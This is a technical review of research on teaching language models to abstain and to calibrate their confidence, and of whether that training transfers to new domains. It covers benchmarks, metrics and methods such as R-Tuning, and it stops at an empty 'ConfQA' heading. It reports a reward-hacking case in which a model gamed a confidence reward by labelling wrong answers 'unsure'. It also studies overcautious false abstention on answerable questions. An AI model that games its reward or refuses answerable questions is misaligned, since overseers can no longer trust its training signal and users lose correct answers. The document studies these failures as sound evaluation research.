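# How far abstention and calibration training transfers to new domains and tasks

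## Abstention, calibration and the kinds of transfer

Large language models usually answer questions fluently whether or not they have the facts. Developers try to correct this with two kinds of training. *Abstention* training teaches a model to decline to answer when it does not know the answer or when the question has none. *Calibration* training teaches it to state a degree of confidence that matches how often it is right. The training data are often synthetic and may cover only a few thousand questions of one type, while users ask about a much wider range of things. *Transfer* is the extent to which the trained behavior also appears on subjects, tasks and languages outside the training data.

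*DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tests abstention with questions about items added to the wiki for the video game Minecraft after a cut-off date, so that neither the models' training nor the wiki pages supplied to them should contain the answer. One question was how many armor points copper horse armor provides (the answer is four). Gemma 4 31B abstained, replying that the supplied pages did not contain the answer. Llama 3.3 70B answered eight. Qwen3 32B said that the game has no such item and that it would therefore give zero points. Thakur and colleagues also count this as a failure, since the model had no way to rule the item out.

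A model that answers 100 trivia questions with 70% confidence each time is calibrated if about 70 of the answers are right, and overconfident if only 45 are. A model that is right 60% of the time and gives 60% confidence for every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the user pick out the wrong answers. That requires *discrimination*, which means higher confidence on correct answers than on incorrect ones. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

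Some writers, including Wen, Yao and colleagues (2025) in their survey *Know Your Limits*, also count refusals of harmful requests as abstention. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) distinguishes safety refusals, which happen because a policy rules out the natural answer, from epistemic abstentions, which happen because confidence is too low. This report covers only epistemic abstention.

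### Unknown and unanswerable questions

An *unknown* question has an answer that a particular model does not know, while an *unanswerable* question is one that nobody could answer as posed. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of each. The unknown question is what joke phrase someone removed from the Wikipedia page for "Dragon" on a leap day before 2008. It has a single answer, which most models will not have memorized. The unanswerable question is a word problem that compares Marissa's chocolate-making with Ruiz's and asks for their total output without giving Ruiz's rate. The useful next step is to look up the joke in the first case and to ask the user for the missing rate in the second.

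Ren and colleagues told 18 models to answer each question or output a label marking either a flaw in the question or a limit of their own. They scored each label by F1, which combines the share of cases a model catches with the share of its flags that are right. On knowledge questions, Qwen3-8B scored 69.8 out of 100 at spotting unanswerable questions and 4.0 at recognizing its own ignorance. Gemini 3 Flash scored 72.0 and 29.0. Not every model had such a wide gap (GPT-4o scored 78.2 and 66.6), but a good score on unanswerable questions is still weak evidence that a model can recognize its own ignorance.

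*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) suggests that judging whether an answer is right and judging whether a question is answerable draw on different signals. The study tested five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters on SelfAware, a mixed set of answerable and unanswerable questions. A classifier using only the probabilities the model gave to its own words separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.84, but answerable from unanswerable questions with only 0.54 to 0.67. A *probe*, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations, reached 0.97 to 0.99 on answerability.

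That last figure overstates how well the probe works. SelfAware's unanswerable questions tend to be philosophical, and a classifier given only the question's vocabulary already reaches 0.87. Wagner therefore repeated the test on CREPE, a set of real Reddit questions, some of which rest on a false assumption. The probe fell to between 0.69 and 0.73, and the probability-based classifier fell to between 0.50 and 0.58, close to chance. The two signals therefore still differ on natural questions, but by much less than on SelfAware.

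### How the training works

Developers usually build abstention data from questions with reference answers. They sample the model's own answer to each question, once or several times, and compare it with the reference. If the model was right, its answer stays as the training target. If it was wrong, "I don't know" replaces the answer. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) likewise defines a known question as one that the initial model answers correctly. To train stated confidence, developers attach a number instead. If seven of ten sampled answers were right, the target might be "70%".

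The labels are specific to the model that produced the answers, so a dataset built for one model will be partly wrong for another. They are also noisy because, as *CalibraRL* (2026) points out, a single wrong answer does not prove that the model lacks the knowledge. A model trained on such labels can learn *false abstention*, which means abstaining on questions it could have answered correctly.

Unanswerable questions need to be made differently, by altering answerable ones. Ren and colleagues took a collection of math problems and made some unsolvable by removing a necessary condition. They made others too hard for the model, left some unchanged, and trained on 5,000 problems in total.

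Developers then use the data in one of two main ways. *Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) shows the model a prompt with the desired response and adjusts its weights to make that response more probable. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), the model writes several responses of its own instead of imitating a given one, an automatic check scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more probable.

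Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* that plain RLVR encourages guessing. If only correct answers are rewarded, even an unlikely guess has a higher expected reward than "I don't know". The remedy is to give wrong answers a lower reward than abstentions. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) uses a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. A model with probability *p* of being right then has an expected reward of *p* − λ(1 − *p*) if it answers, which is better than abstaining only when *p* is above λ/(1 + λ). With λ = 3, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

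### Early evidence on transfer

Classifiers that may decline to classify date back to at least the 1950s, but the question of how they behave on unfamiliar text is much newer. It comes from *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (Kamath, Jia and Liang, 2020). They trained BERT, a small language model by current standards, on SQuAD, a dataset in which each answer is a phrase in a Wikipedia passage. They then tested it on an even mixture of SQuAD and one of five other datasets, and measured the share of questions it could answer while staying 80% accurate on those it did answer.

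The simplest policy is to answer whenever the model gives its top answer a high enough probability. This worked poorly on the mixture because no single cut-off suited both SQuAD and the other questions. When the probability was 0.6, the answer was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and about 45% elsewhere. The policy could answer 48.2% of the questions. Kamath and colleagues then trained a *calibrator*, a separate classifier that predicts whether the model's answer is correct from the passage length, the answer length and the model's five highest probabilities. Training the calibrator on SQuAD alone raised the share of questions answered to 53.7%. When half of its training examples came from a second dataset that was not in the test, the share rose to 56.1%.

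Data from one unfamiliar domain thus helped on another, though the gain of 2.4 points was less than half the gain from the calibrator alone, and a perfect ranking of the same answers would have allowed 74.9%. The gain also depended on how similar the datasets were. TriviaQA and SearchQA, which both use web snippets, helped each other, while no dataset helped much with HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. The second dataset was more useful for training the calibrator to predict the model's errors than for training the question-answering model itself, which reached only 51.8% without a calibrator.

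Kamath and colleagues also retrained the model on a version of SQuAD that includes unanswerable questions, but this hardly changed its ability to predict its own errors. Low confidence was in turn a poor sign that a question was unanswerable. Using it to identify unanswerable questions scored 54.0%, compared with 48.9% for giving every question the same verdict.

Wen and colleagues later asked whether abstention can be a "meta-capability that transcends specific tasks or domains". The evidence they had was contradictory. The R-Tuning paper, which introduced an early fine-tuning method, had argued that the skill is independent of the task, while Feng and colleagues had found that such tuning generalizes poorly across domains and models. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) still cites the negative result. Part of the difficulty is that "generalize" covers several kinds of change, and a method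 may work under one but not another.

### Five axes of transfer

| Axis | Training data | Test case |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Trivia about films and cities | Scales in South Indian classical music |
| Reason for abstaining | Questions with a false premise | Questions whose answer changed after training |
| Answer format | Multiple choice with an "I don't know" option | A one-page biography in which some dates are unknown to the model |
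| Setting | A single question in a chat | An agent told to cancel "the booking" when there are two |
| Language | English | The same questions in Yoruba |

Madhusudhan, Yadav and colleagues (2024) wrote 900 multiple-choice questions on Carnatic music for *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?*, choosing the subject because models are trained on little text about it. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-4 Turbo chose the "I don't know / none of the above" option on 32.8% of the questions that had no correct choice. The models abstained well on simple factual questions and much worse on reasoning and on thinly documented subjects. None had special abstention training for the test, so these results are a baseline for such training to improve on.

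Reasons for abstaining are more varied than the split between unknown and unanswerable questions suggests. *AbstentionBench* (2025) sorts its datasets into six scenarios: no agreed answer exists, the premise is false, the model's information may be out of date, the question is subjective, the context lacks a key detail, or the user's intent is unclear. Only the out-of-date scenario comes close to the ordinary case, in which the answer is settled but the model doesn't know it. A model trained to abstain on trivia questions it had answered wrongly would therefore face mostly new reasons to abstain on this benchmark, even on familiar subjects.

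The form abstaining takes depends on the task format. In multiple choice, it is one of the listed options. In a biography, the model has to leave out one date and keep the rest, and Ravikumar leaves such partial answers as an open problem. For an agent, a model that takes actions through software tools, abstaining means not acting. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tests this with some tasks on which the agent should act and others on which it should not, so an agent that never acts gains nothing overall. Wen and colleagues also report large gaps between languages with a lot of training text and those with little.

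### Information, report and threshold

Training can make a model abstain more by changing the *information* the model holds about its own reliability, the way it *reports* that information in words or actions, or the confidence *threshold* above which it answers.

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o 1,000 four-option questions and recorded its confidence in each answer, then asked the same questions again with an option to abstain. Confidence in the first round predicted abstention in the second, and the model was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%. When the researchers told the model to use a different threshold, its abstention rate changed, but first-round confidence still predicted which questions it would skip. The threshold is therefore at least partly separate from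 the confidence the model acts on.

In a second model, Gemma 3 27B, probes on the activations just before the answer could partly predict both the model's probability-based confidence and the confidence it stated in words. Each prediction held up after controlling for the other measure, so each measure captures only part of a richer internal state. But that state held little information about which answers were right (AUROC 0.59), so better reporting could have done little for Gemma on these questions.

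Information should transfer wherever the model already has it. Wagner's probe, trained on SelfAware and applied unchanged to CREPE, scored 0.65 to 0.70, not far below a probe trained on CREPE, so the two datasets share some of the signal. Training may not need to add any information. In *AbstentionOPSD* (2026), probes detected missing premises equally well before and after training, even though the training sharply changed how often the model abstained. Where training does add information, it may be quite local, since a model that learns it is bad at recalling minor footballers' birthdays does not learn from this how well it knows chemistry.

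A way of reporting an internal state should carry over to any subject that puts the model in the same state. It is less likely to carry over to a new format, setting or language, because these change the words or actions the model must use to report. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) cites a finding that the confidence a model expresses on static questions fails to predict how it behaves in interaction. A model can also learn to respond to the wrong cue. Because vocabulary alone is a strong cue on SelfAware, a model could learn to say "I don't know" to anything that sounds philosophical, do very well on held-out SelfAware questions, and fail on CREPE.

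The threshold for answering probably transfers most easily, but this is also the kind of transfer most easily mistaken for success, because a general reluctance to answer applies to every subject, including those the model knows. Thakur and colleagues tested three models that other groups had fine-tuned to abstain. One, Trust-Align 3B, acknowledged missing knowledge on 89.3% of the unanswerable Minecraft questions, up from 35.7% for the model it was built on, but it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. All three had the same or nearly the same trade-off between answering and abstaining as ordinary models. In *Honesty Is a Race*, a large enough penalty for wrong answers made a model abstain even on problems it had always solved.

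Signal detection theory in psychology separates the ability to tell two cases apart from the readiness to say "yes". *AgentAbstain* applies this distinction to agents and reports a separate number for each. Between two generations of DeepSeek's models, abstention changed because the threshold for acting moved. The bias toward acting rose from 0.49 to 0.76, while the ability to tell when to abstain barely changed, from 1.27 to 1.32.

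## How to test whether the training has transferred

The first step is to choose which kind of transfer to test. A developer who trained a model on English trivia and wants to know how it handles other subjects should change only the subject and keep the language, answer format and reason for abstaining the same. Multiple-choice medical questions with missing patient details would change the subject, format and reason at once, so a bad score wouldn't show which change caused it.

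### Choosing the test questions

The test questions should come from datasets that were not used in training, because other questions from a training dataset may share its telltale wording, as SelfAware's do. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) describes another example, in models that answer questions about a robot's surroundings. After fine-tuning, the models had high *recall* (the share of questions calling for abstention on which a model abstains) and high *precision* (the share of its abstentions that are appropriate). But the scores barely changed when the researchers supplied random images or none, and a simple classifier that saw only the text did equally well, so the models had learned which wordings went with abstaining. A developer can run the same check on questions about a text by swapping or removing the passage and seeing whether the abstentions change.

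Each unanswerable question also needs an answerable partner that is as similar to it as possible. Without such controls, a model that always abstains would get a perfect score. One study of reinforcement learning on synthetic unanswerable math problems had none. *AbstentionBench* makes pairs from GSM8K, a set of school math problems, by keeping each original and adding a copy without the text before the final question. The unanswerable copies are shorter, however, so a model could learn to abstain on short questions. Removing a single number instead would be a stricter test.

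Questions close to the ones that call for abstention are useful controls. Vasisht, Kaur and Pruthi (2024), in *Knowledge Graph Guided Evaluation of Abstention Techniques*, made models decline a harmless topic such as rivers. They then tested narrower topics (the Nile), which the models should also decline, and neighboring topics (oceans), which they should still answer. The models were refusing a named topic rather than admitting ignorance, but the design would work for either. Abstention rates on the narrower topics fell by 19% on average, but by only 7% after SFT. However, the SFT data included questions on narrower topics, so part of that advantage isn't transfer. Ordinary conversation is also a useful control, because a steering vector (a direction added to a model's activations) that triggers abstention can also trigger it in small talk.

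### Choosing the baselines

The developer should give the same questions to the model as it was before training, once with an ordinary prompt and once with a prompt that asks it to abstain where appropriate. Writing a prompt takes much less work than training, so training is worthwhile only if it gives better results. The prompt in *AbstentionBench* instructs the model to say "I don't know" when the evidence is insufficient, and to ask for clarification when a question is underspecified or makes a wrong assumption. This prompt raised recall in both ordinary and reasoning models with little loss of precision. It is a demanding baseline because it describes most of the situations in the test.

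### Counting right answers, errors and abstentions

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. Two training runs each cut its errors from 40 to 20. One makes the model abstain on half the questions at random, and the other makes it abstain mostly on questions it would have gotten wrong.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy among attempted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60% |
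| Blanket caution | 30 | 20 | 50 | 60% |
| Selective caution | 55 | 20 | 25 | 73% |

*Accuracy among attempted answers* is the number of right answers divided by the total number of right and wrong answers. Blanket caution leaves it at 60% and loses the user 30 right answers, while selective caution raises it to 73% and loses five. A report that gave only the error rate would make the two runs look equally good, so developers should publish the number of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

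Higher accuracy among attempted answers doesn't prove that training improved the model's judgment of what it knows. If the model's confidence already partly separates right answers from wrong ones, raising the threshold for answering will also increase this accuracy. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (Pan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used prompts to make five models more or less cautious on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and found that accuracy among attempted answers rose in all five as they became more cautious. A fair comparison therefore sets the trained and untrained models to the same abstention rate, or uses a score that depends only on which questions the model skips.

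Pan and colleagues propose such a score, the *Refusal Index*. It is the rank correlation between a model's probability of abstaining on a question and its probability of getting that question wrong. They estimate it by running the test twice, first letting the model abstain and then making it answer the questions it skipped. They count the right and wrong answers separately for skipped and attempted questions, which gives four counts. The method treats the tendencies to abstain and to err as two correlated normal variables, each with a cut-off, and finds the correlation ρ that makes the four counts most likely. The index is (6/π) arcsin(ρ/2).

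In the invented example, the model with blanket caution would get 30 of its 50 skipped questions right, the same 60% as on the questions it attempted, so its index is zero. The model with selective caution would get only five of its 25 skipped questions right, so its index is about 0.7. In the SimpleQA test, the index changed by 0.07 on average between the least and most cautious prompts, compared with 0.49 for accuracy among attempted answers (both on a normalized scale). The average is small partly because the index moved in opposite directions for different models, from −0.19 for one Qwen model to +0.42 for Gemma 3 12B. The index is steadier than the alternatives, but a developer should still check it under more than one prompt.

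Finally, the developer should run the test with and without any instruction that appeared in the training prompts. If every training prompt included an instruction to say "I don't know" when unsure, the model may have learned to abstain only when that instruction is present, and few users will type it. If the trained model does well with the instruction but does no better than the untrained model when the instruction is removed, it has only become better at following the instruction.

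### Scoring stated confidence

Three measures are common when a model states its confidence as a number:

- *Expected calibration error* (ECE) groups answers into bins by confidence. It takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to the number of answers in each bin. Zero is perfect.
- The *Brier score* is the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the stated confidence and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. It depends on both calibration and discrimination.
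- *AUROC* is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half.

Expected calibration error (ECE) can get much worse in a harder domain even when the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones as well as before. In this invented example, a model answers 100 questions in each domain and states either 80% or 30% confidence in each answer.

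| | Familiar domain | Harder domain |
|---|---|---|
| Right at 80% confidence | 48 of 60 (80%) | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| Right at 30% confidence | 12 of 40 (30%) | 4 of 60 (7%) |
| ECE | 0 | 0.30 |
| Brier score | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| AUROC | 0.75 | 0.75 |

In both domains the model gives 80% confidence to four-fifths of its right answers and three-tenths of its wrong ones, so AUROC stays the same. Calibration fails because the model's confidence doesn't account for the new questions being harder. A developer could use a small labeled sample from the new domain to correct this, reading "80%" as 40% and "30%" as 7%. Relabeling like this can't restore the ranking if the model's confidence no longer separates right answers from wrong ones.

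A model that gave 20% confidence to every answer in the harder domain would have an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.16. Both scores are better than those of the model in the table, but its AUROC would be only 0.5. A test of calibration transfer therefore needs AUROC alongside ECE or the Brier score, with the untrained model's scores in the same domain for comparison.

### AbstentionBench

*AbstentionBench*, from researchers at Meta, has more than 35,000 questions from 20 datasets. Sixteen of the datasets already existed in suitable form, and the other four consist of altered math and science questions. The table shows how the datasets fit into the six scenarios and gives the recall of one small model, Llama 3.1 8B.

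| Scenario | Datasets | Example | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | BIG-Bench Known Unknowns; parts of CoCoNot and KUQ | Which country will host the 2050 Olympics? | 0.79 |
| False premise | FalseQA, (QA)²; parts of CoCoNot and KUQ | When did George Orwell write *Tom Sawyer*? | 0.53 |
| Out-of-date information | FreshQA; part of CoCoNot | What is the latest audience score for a current TV series? | 0.95 |
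| Subjective | MoralChoice; parts of CoCoNot and KUQ | Who is the most innovative living inventor? | 0.73 |
| Missing context | ALCUNA, BBQ, BIG-Bench Disambiguate, MediQ, MuSiQue, QASPER, SQuAD 2.0, WorldSense, UMWP, and altered versions of GSM8K, GPQA and MMLU math | How fast is a ladder sliding, if nobody gives its length? | 0.69 |
| Unclear intent | SituatedQA (geography); parts of CoCoNot and KUQ | When did "we" last miss the NCAA tournament? | 0.82 |

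Twelve of the 20 datasets test missing context, so an average over datasets mostly reflects that scenario. Results also vary widely between datasets. Models were nearly perfect on Known Unknowns but caught almost none of the unanswerable cases in MediQ, which removes the patient's details from medical questions. Even within the missing-context scenario, Llama 3.1 8B had a recall of 0.91 on the altered GSM8K questions and 0.53 on the altered GPQA questions, which cover graduate-level science. The researchers deleted context from both sets in the same way, but GSM8K is open-ended and GPQA is multiple choice, so the gap could come from the format as well as the subject.

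Larger models were hardly better. Average recall was 0.66 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.64 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.68 for Llama 3.1 405B. The best average was 0.71, for Qwen 2.5 32B. Precision was close to 1 for most models on most datasets, so the usual failure was answering when they should have abstained.

To see when models acquire this behavior, the researchers tested Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training: SFT, then preference training on pairs of better and worse responses, then RLVR.

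| Stage | 8B recall | 8B accuracy | 70B recall | 70B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| After SFT | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| After preference training | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| After RLVR | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.79 |

Preference training brought the largest gain in recall at both sizes. In the 8B model, SFT raised recall in most scenarios but sharply reduced it on questions with missing context, so learning to abstain for other reasons did not carry over to this one. The researchers suspect that the training data contained few such questions. Part of the gain elsewhere may not be transfer, because Tülu's training data included CoCoNot's training questions and AbstentionBench uses other CoCoNot questions. The researchers conclude that RLVR harms abstention, but the drop in these averages is only 0.01 to 0.02.

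Training models to reason at length had a much larger effect. Recall fell from 0.66 to 0.46 when Llama 3.3 70B became DeepSeek R1 Distill, and from 0.71 to 0.43 when Qwen 2.5 32B became s1.1, while accuracy rose by three and five points. Recall fell even on math and science, the subjects of the reasoning training. Both models learned to reason by imitating text from a stronger reasoning model, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

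The reasoning models often identified the problem but answered anyway. Given the ladder question, s1.1 wrote that the length was missing, tried several lengths, and chose 6√2 meters per second from the options. Letting s1.1 reason for longer raised its accuracy but left recall unchanged or lowered it. More reasoning had a mixed effect on OpenAI's o1.

*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) found a similar pattern in newer tests on six model families. Reasoning models did worse at abstaining than at answering, and the gap was larger than in versions of the same models without reasoning training. The reasoning models also wrote long chains of reasoning on questions where they should have abstained.

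The scoring on AbstentionBench has weaknesses that matter when differences in scores are small. The judge is a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, which agreed with human labels 88% of the time. Its prompt includes the label showing whether the model should have abstained, which could bias its verdict. The judge also counts clarifying questions, corrections of a false premise and heavily hedged answers as abstentions, so a model can score high without saying "I don't know". The FreshQA labels are also aging, because they mark a question as unanswerable if its answer changed between late October and mid-December 2024, and newer models may have learned the new answers in training.

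Researchers were still using the benchmark in 2026, but not always in the same way. *AbstentionOPSD* keeps the original judge prompts. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) uses a two-stage method to detect abstention. It also takes each model's most probable output, whereas the original study mostly sampled at random. Scores from different papers may therefore differ for reasons unrelated to training.

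### How often current models guess

The newest figures for leading models come from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering. Version 1.1, from October 2026, leaves out questions that had become too easy, and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists it with 3,000. The test's *hallucination rate* is meant to show how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer. It is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, including partial answers and abstentions.

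In autumn 2026 these rates varied widely. The lowest in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* were 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 14% for Command A+. OpenAI's newest models, run at maximum reasoning effort, guessed far more often than those models. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, although Astra had the second-highest accuracy of any model.

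A low hallucination rate can also come from blanket caution. In the invented example of 100 questions, the rate is 100% before training, 29% with blanket caution and 44% with selective caution, so the less useful model looks better. The benchmark's net score, which runs from −100 to 100, corrects for this by subtracting wrong answers from right ones. The score is 20 before training, 10 with blanket caution and 35 with selective caution.

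The net score can also favor a less accurate model that guesses less often. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on the v1.1 leaderboard, at 68%, but its net score was 46, which implies that it answered about 22% of all questions wrongly, or roughly two-thirds of those it didn't get right. Gemini 4 Carbon had a net score of 54, which together with its hallucination rate implies that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong.

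Comparing successive models from one developer can show whether a drop in guessing also reduced the number of right answers. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the hallucination rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra with no loss of accuracy, whereas blanket caution alone would have lowered accuracy. But the two models differ in much more than their abstention training, so the comparison can't show that this training caused the improvement. Those tests also used the older set of questions, so the 51% is not comparable with the 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

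## Supervised training to say "I don't know", and which questions to train on

Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest way to teach a language model to abstain. The developer chooses the training questions, what the model should write when it doesn't know the answer, and whether the training prompts include an instruction to abstain. The last two choices can affect transfer as much as the choice of questions, although researchers often credit transfer to the questions.

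### R-Tuning and the "meta-skill" claim

Newer studies still use as a baseline the method that Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, introduced. It has three steps:

1. The model answers every training question once. A question counts as certain if the answer matches the reference, and as uncertain if it does not.
2. The developer writes out each question with its correct answer and adds a follow-up question asking whether the model is sure. The text ends with "I am sure" for certain questions and "I am unsure" for uncertain ones.
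3. Fine-tuning teaches the model to produce both the answer and the closing phrase.

The trained model first answers a user's question. The software then appends the follow-up question and measures the probability the model assigns to "sure." This design teaches the model the correct answers even for questions it got wrong. A variant instead replaces those answers with phrases such as "It is impossible to know."

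Zhang and colleagues first tested transfer between subjects. They trained on about half of the subject areas in a dataset and tested on the rest, using ParaRel (single facts, such as a politician's citizenship) and MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions). They also tested the original model on the questions the trained model chose to answer, to separate good selection from any gain in knowledge. The table gives their results for the variant with LLaMA 13B. The last column is calculated from the other figures.

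| Test questions | Share answered after training | Original model's accuracy on answered questions | Original model's accuracy on skipped questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, same subjects | 44% | 79% | 12% |
| ParaRel, new subjects | 30% | 69% | 20% |
| MMLU, same subjects | 43% | 56% | 31% |
| MMLU, new subjects | 48% | 63% | 34% |

The trained model was clearly selective on new subjects, although on ParaRel it was less selective there than on the subjects it had trained on. This is good evidence of transfer between subjects when the question format stays the same. But selectivity depended on how much the model knew. A 3B model whose MMLU accuracy was close to guessing answered only 2% of the MMLU questions on new subjects, and the original model was hardly more accurate on those questions than on the ones the trained model declined.

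The "meta-skill" claim rests on a second experiment. Zhang and colleagues trained one model on five datasets together: ParaRel, MMLU, HotpotQA, and two sets that ask whether evidence supports a claim (WiCE and FEVER). They tested it on HaluEval-QA, which was not in the training data, and compared it with a model fine-tuned on the same questions with correct answers and no expressions of doubt.

Their measure was *average precision* (AP). To calculate it, they ranked a model's answers from most to least confident, took the accuracy of the list down to each right answer, and averaged those accuracies. If a model gives two right answers and one wrong one, AP is 1 when the wrong answer comes last and 0.58 when it comes first. A random ranking gives an AP close to the model's overall accuracy, so AP can rise simply because a model answers more questions correctly.

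On HaluEval-QA, R-Tuning scored 73.9 out of 100 with the 3B model, 77.2 with the 7B and 80.4 with the 13B, compared with 72.1, 76.2 and 75.7 for ordinary fine-tuning. These gains of one to five points are much smaller than the 10 to 16 points on HotpotQA, which was in the training data. HaluEval-QA is also fairly similar to HotpotQA. Both supply background text and ask questions such as which of two tennis players won more Grand Slam titles. On MMLU, ordinary fine-tuning did better at all three sizes, even though MMLU was in the training data.

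Results on one unseen dataset are weak evidence that abstention is a skill independent of the task. Zhang and colleagues also conclude that training on several tasks strengthens this skill, but they do not report a comparison with models trained on a single dataset and tested on HaluEval-QA.

R-Tuning abstained on 87% to 99% of unanswerable questions, which had false premises, invented concepts or no known answer. These tests have a different weakness because they included no answerable questions as controls, even though SelfAware, one of the three sources, contains 2,337 of them.

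The evidence on calibration is somewhat stronger. In another variant, the model answers each training question ten times, and the half of the questions with the most varied answers get the "unsure" label. Its expected calibration error on ParaRel rose from 0.02 to 0.06 on familiar subjects to 0.05 to 0.13 on new ones. That was still well below the 0.26 to 0.29 on new subjects for an ordinarily fine-tuned model whose confidence was the share of ten answers that agreed.

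### Alignment for Honesty

A few weeks later, Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Alignment for Honesty*, tested transfer with answerable controls. They trained Llama 2 Chat 13B on 8,000 TriviaQA questions, sampling ten answers to each, and compared several ways of turning the samples into training targets:

- *Absolute* treats a question as known if at least one of the ten answers is right. The target is a right answer for known questions and an apology for the rest.
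- *Confidence-Verb* divides the questions in the same way but begins each known answer with a phrase showing how sure the model should be.
- *Multisample* uses all ten samples, keeping each right answer and replacing each wrong one with an apology. A question that the model gets right three times in ten therefore appears with three answers and seven apologies.

They tested these methods on three sets outside the training data. The first contained clearly worded questions from Natural Questions, a dataset of Google searches. The second contained 1,000 questions about scientific papers published in 2023, which the model could not have known about. The third contained 1,000 questions that the model had generated and could almost certainly answer.

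In the table, "unknown" is how often the model abstained on questions it could answer neither before nor after training. "False" is the share of previously correct answers that it replaced with an abstention.

| Method | TriviaQA: unknown / false | Natural Questions: unknown / false | 2023 papers: unknown | Familiar questions: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 34% / 13% | 20% / 5% | 29% | 2% |
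| Absolute | 48% / 10% | 31% / 10% | 34% | 8% |
| Confidence-Verb | 59% / 11% | 51% / 14% | 80% | 4% |
| Multisample | 68% / 16% | 65% / 24% | 86% | 9% |

Training carried over to Natural Questions and had more effect than a prompt. But with Multisample, false abstention rose from 16% to 24% while abstention on unknown questions fell slightly, so the model was less selective outside its training data. The contrast between the 2023 papers and the familiar questions looks much stronger, but those two sets also differ in topic, so a model that had learned to abstain whenever a question mentions a research paper would do well on both.

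The differences between the methods are more informative because all of them used the same training questions. Absolute and Confidence-Verb also treated the same questions as known, but Confidence-Verb added a phrase of confidence to the known answers. This raised abstention on the 2023 papers from 34% to 80% and reduced false abstentions on the familiar questions. How the training targets express uncertainty can therefore greatly affect transfer.

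### The problem of false abstention

The negative finding in *Don't Hallucinate, Abstain* (Feng et al., 2024) does not necessarily contradict the HaluEval-QA result. AP measures only whether right answers rank above wrong ones, so a model could keep a useful ranking in a new domain even if its threshold for saying "unsure" became badly wrong.

A retest of R-Tuning fits that explanation. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* trained Llama 3 8B on ParaRel alone and tested it on TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SciQ, a set of science exam questions. Its reliability score, out of 100, combines how well the model keeps answering the questions it originally got right with how well it abstains on those it got wrong.

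| Method | ParaRel (training dataset) | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with examples of abstaining | 63.2 | 44.5 | 53.0 | 54.5 |
| R-Tuning | 79.0 | 49.5 | 43.5 | 39.5 |
| SFT, labels from varied answers | 76.6 | 47.7 | 40.0 | 31.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, same labels | 73.9 | 65.0 | 49.5 | 57.0 |
| Semantic confidence reward | 74.3 | 70.8 | 61.3 | 62.3 |

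R-Tuning had the best score on ParaRel but scored lower than a prompt on two of the three new datasets because it abstained too often. On SciQ, training reduced the share of questions the model answered correctly from 65.3% to 14.6%, compared with a drop from 48.8% to 40.5% on ParaRel. The pattern was similar on Qwen 2.5 7B, where R-Tuning scored 82.7 on ParaRel but between 38.7 and 54.4 elsewhere.

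The new method in the last row uses reinforcement learning. The model writes ten answers to each question and marks each one "sure" or "unsure". A separate language model groups the answers by meaning. An answer in a group of at least five earns a reward if marked "sure", and an answer in a smaller group earns one if marked "unsure". A correct answer earns a further reward. Without the reward for correctness, the model learned to collect rewards by giving wrong, low-confidence answers and marking them "unsure", so it abstained on almost everything.

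The methods in the third and fourth rows of the table both measure uncertainty by how much the meaning of repeated answers varies, and they differ mainly in the type of training. Reinforcement learning scored 10 to 26 points higher than supervised fine-tuning on the new datasets, although it was slightly worse on ParaRel. Judging each answer separately added another 5 to 12 points. Supervised fine-tuning itself therefore seems partly responsible for the poor transfer, at least when the training data are as uniform as ParaRel's.

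### ConfQA

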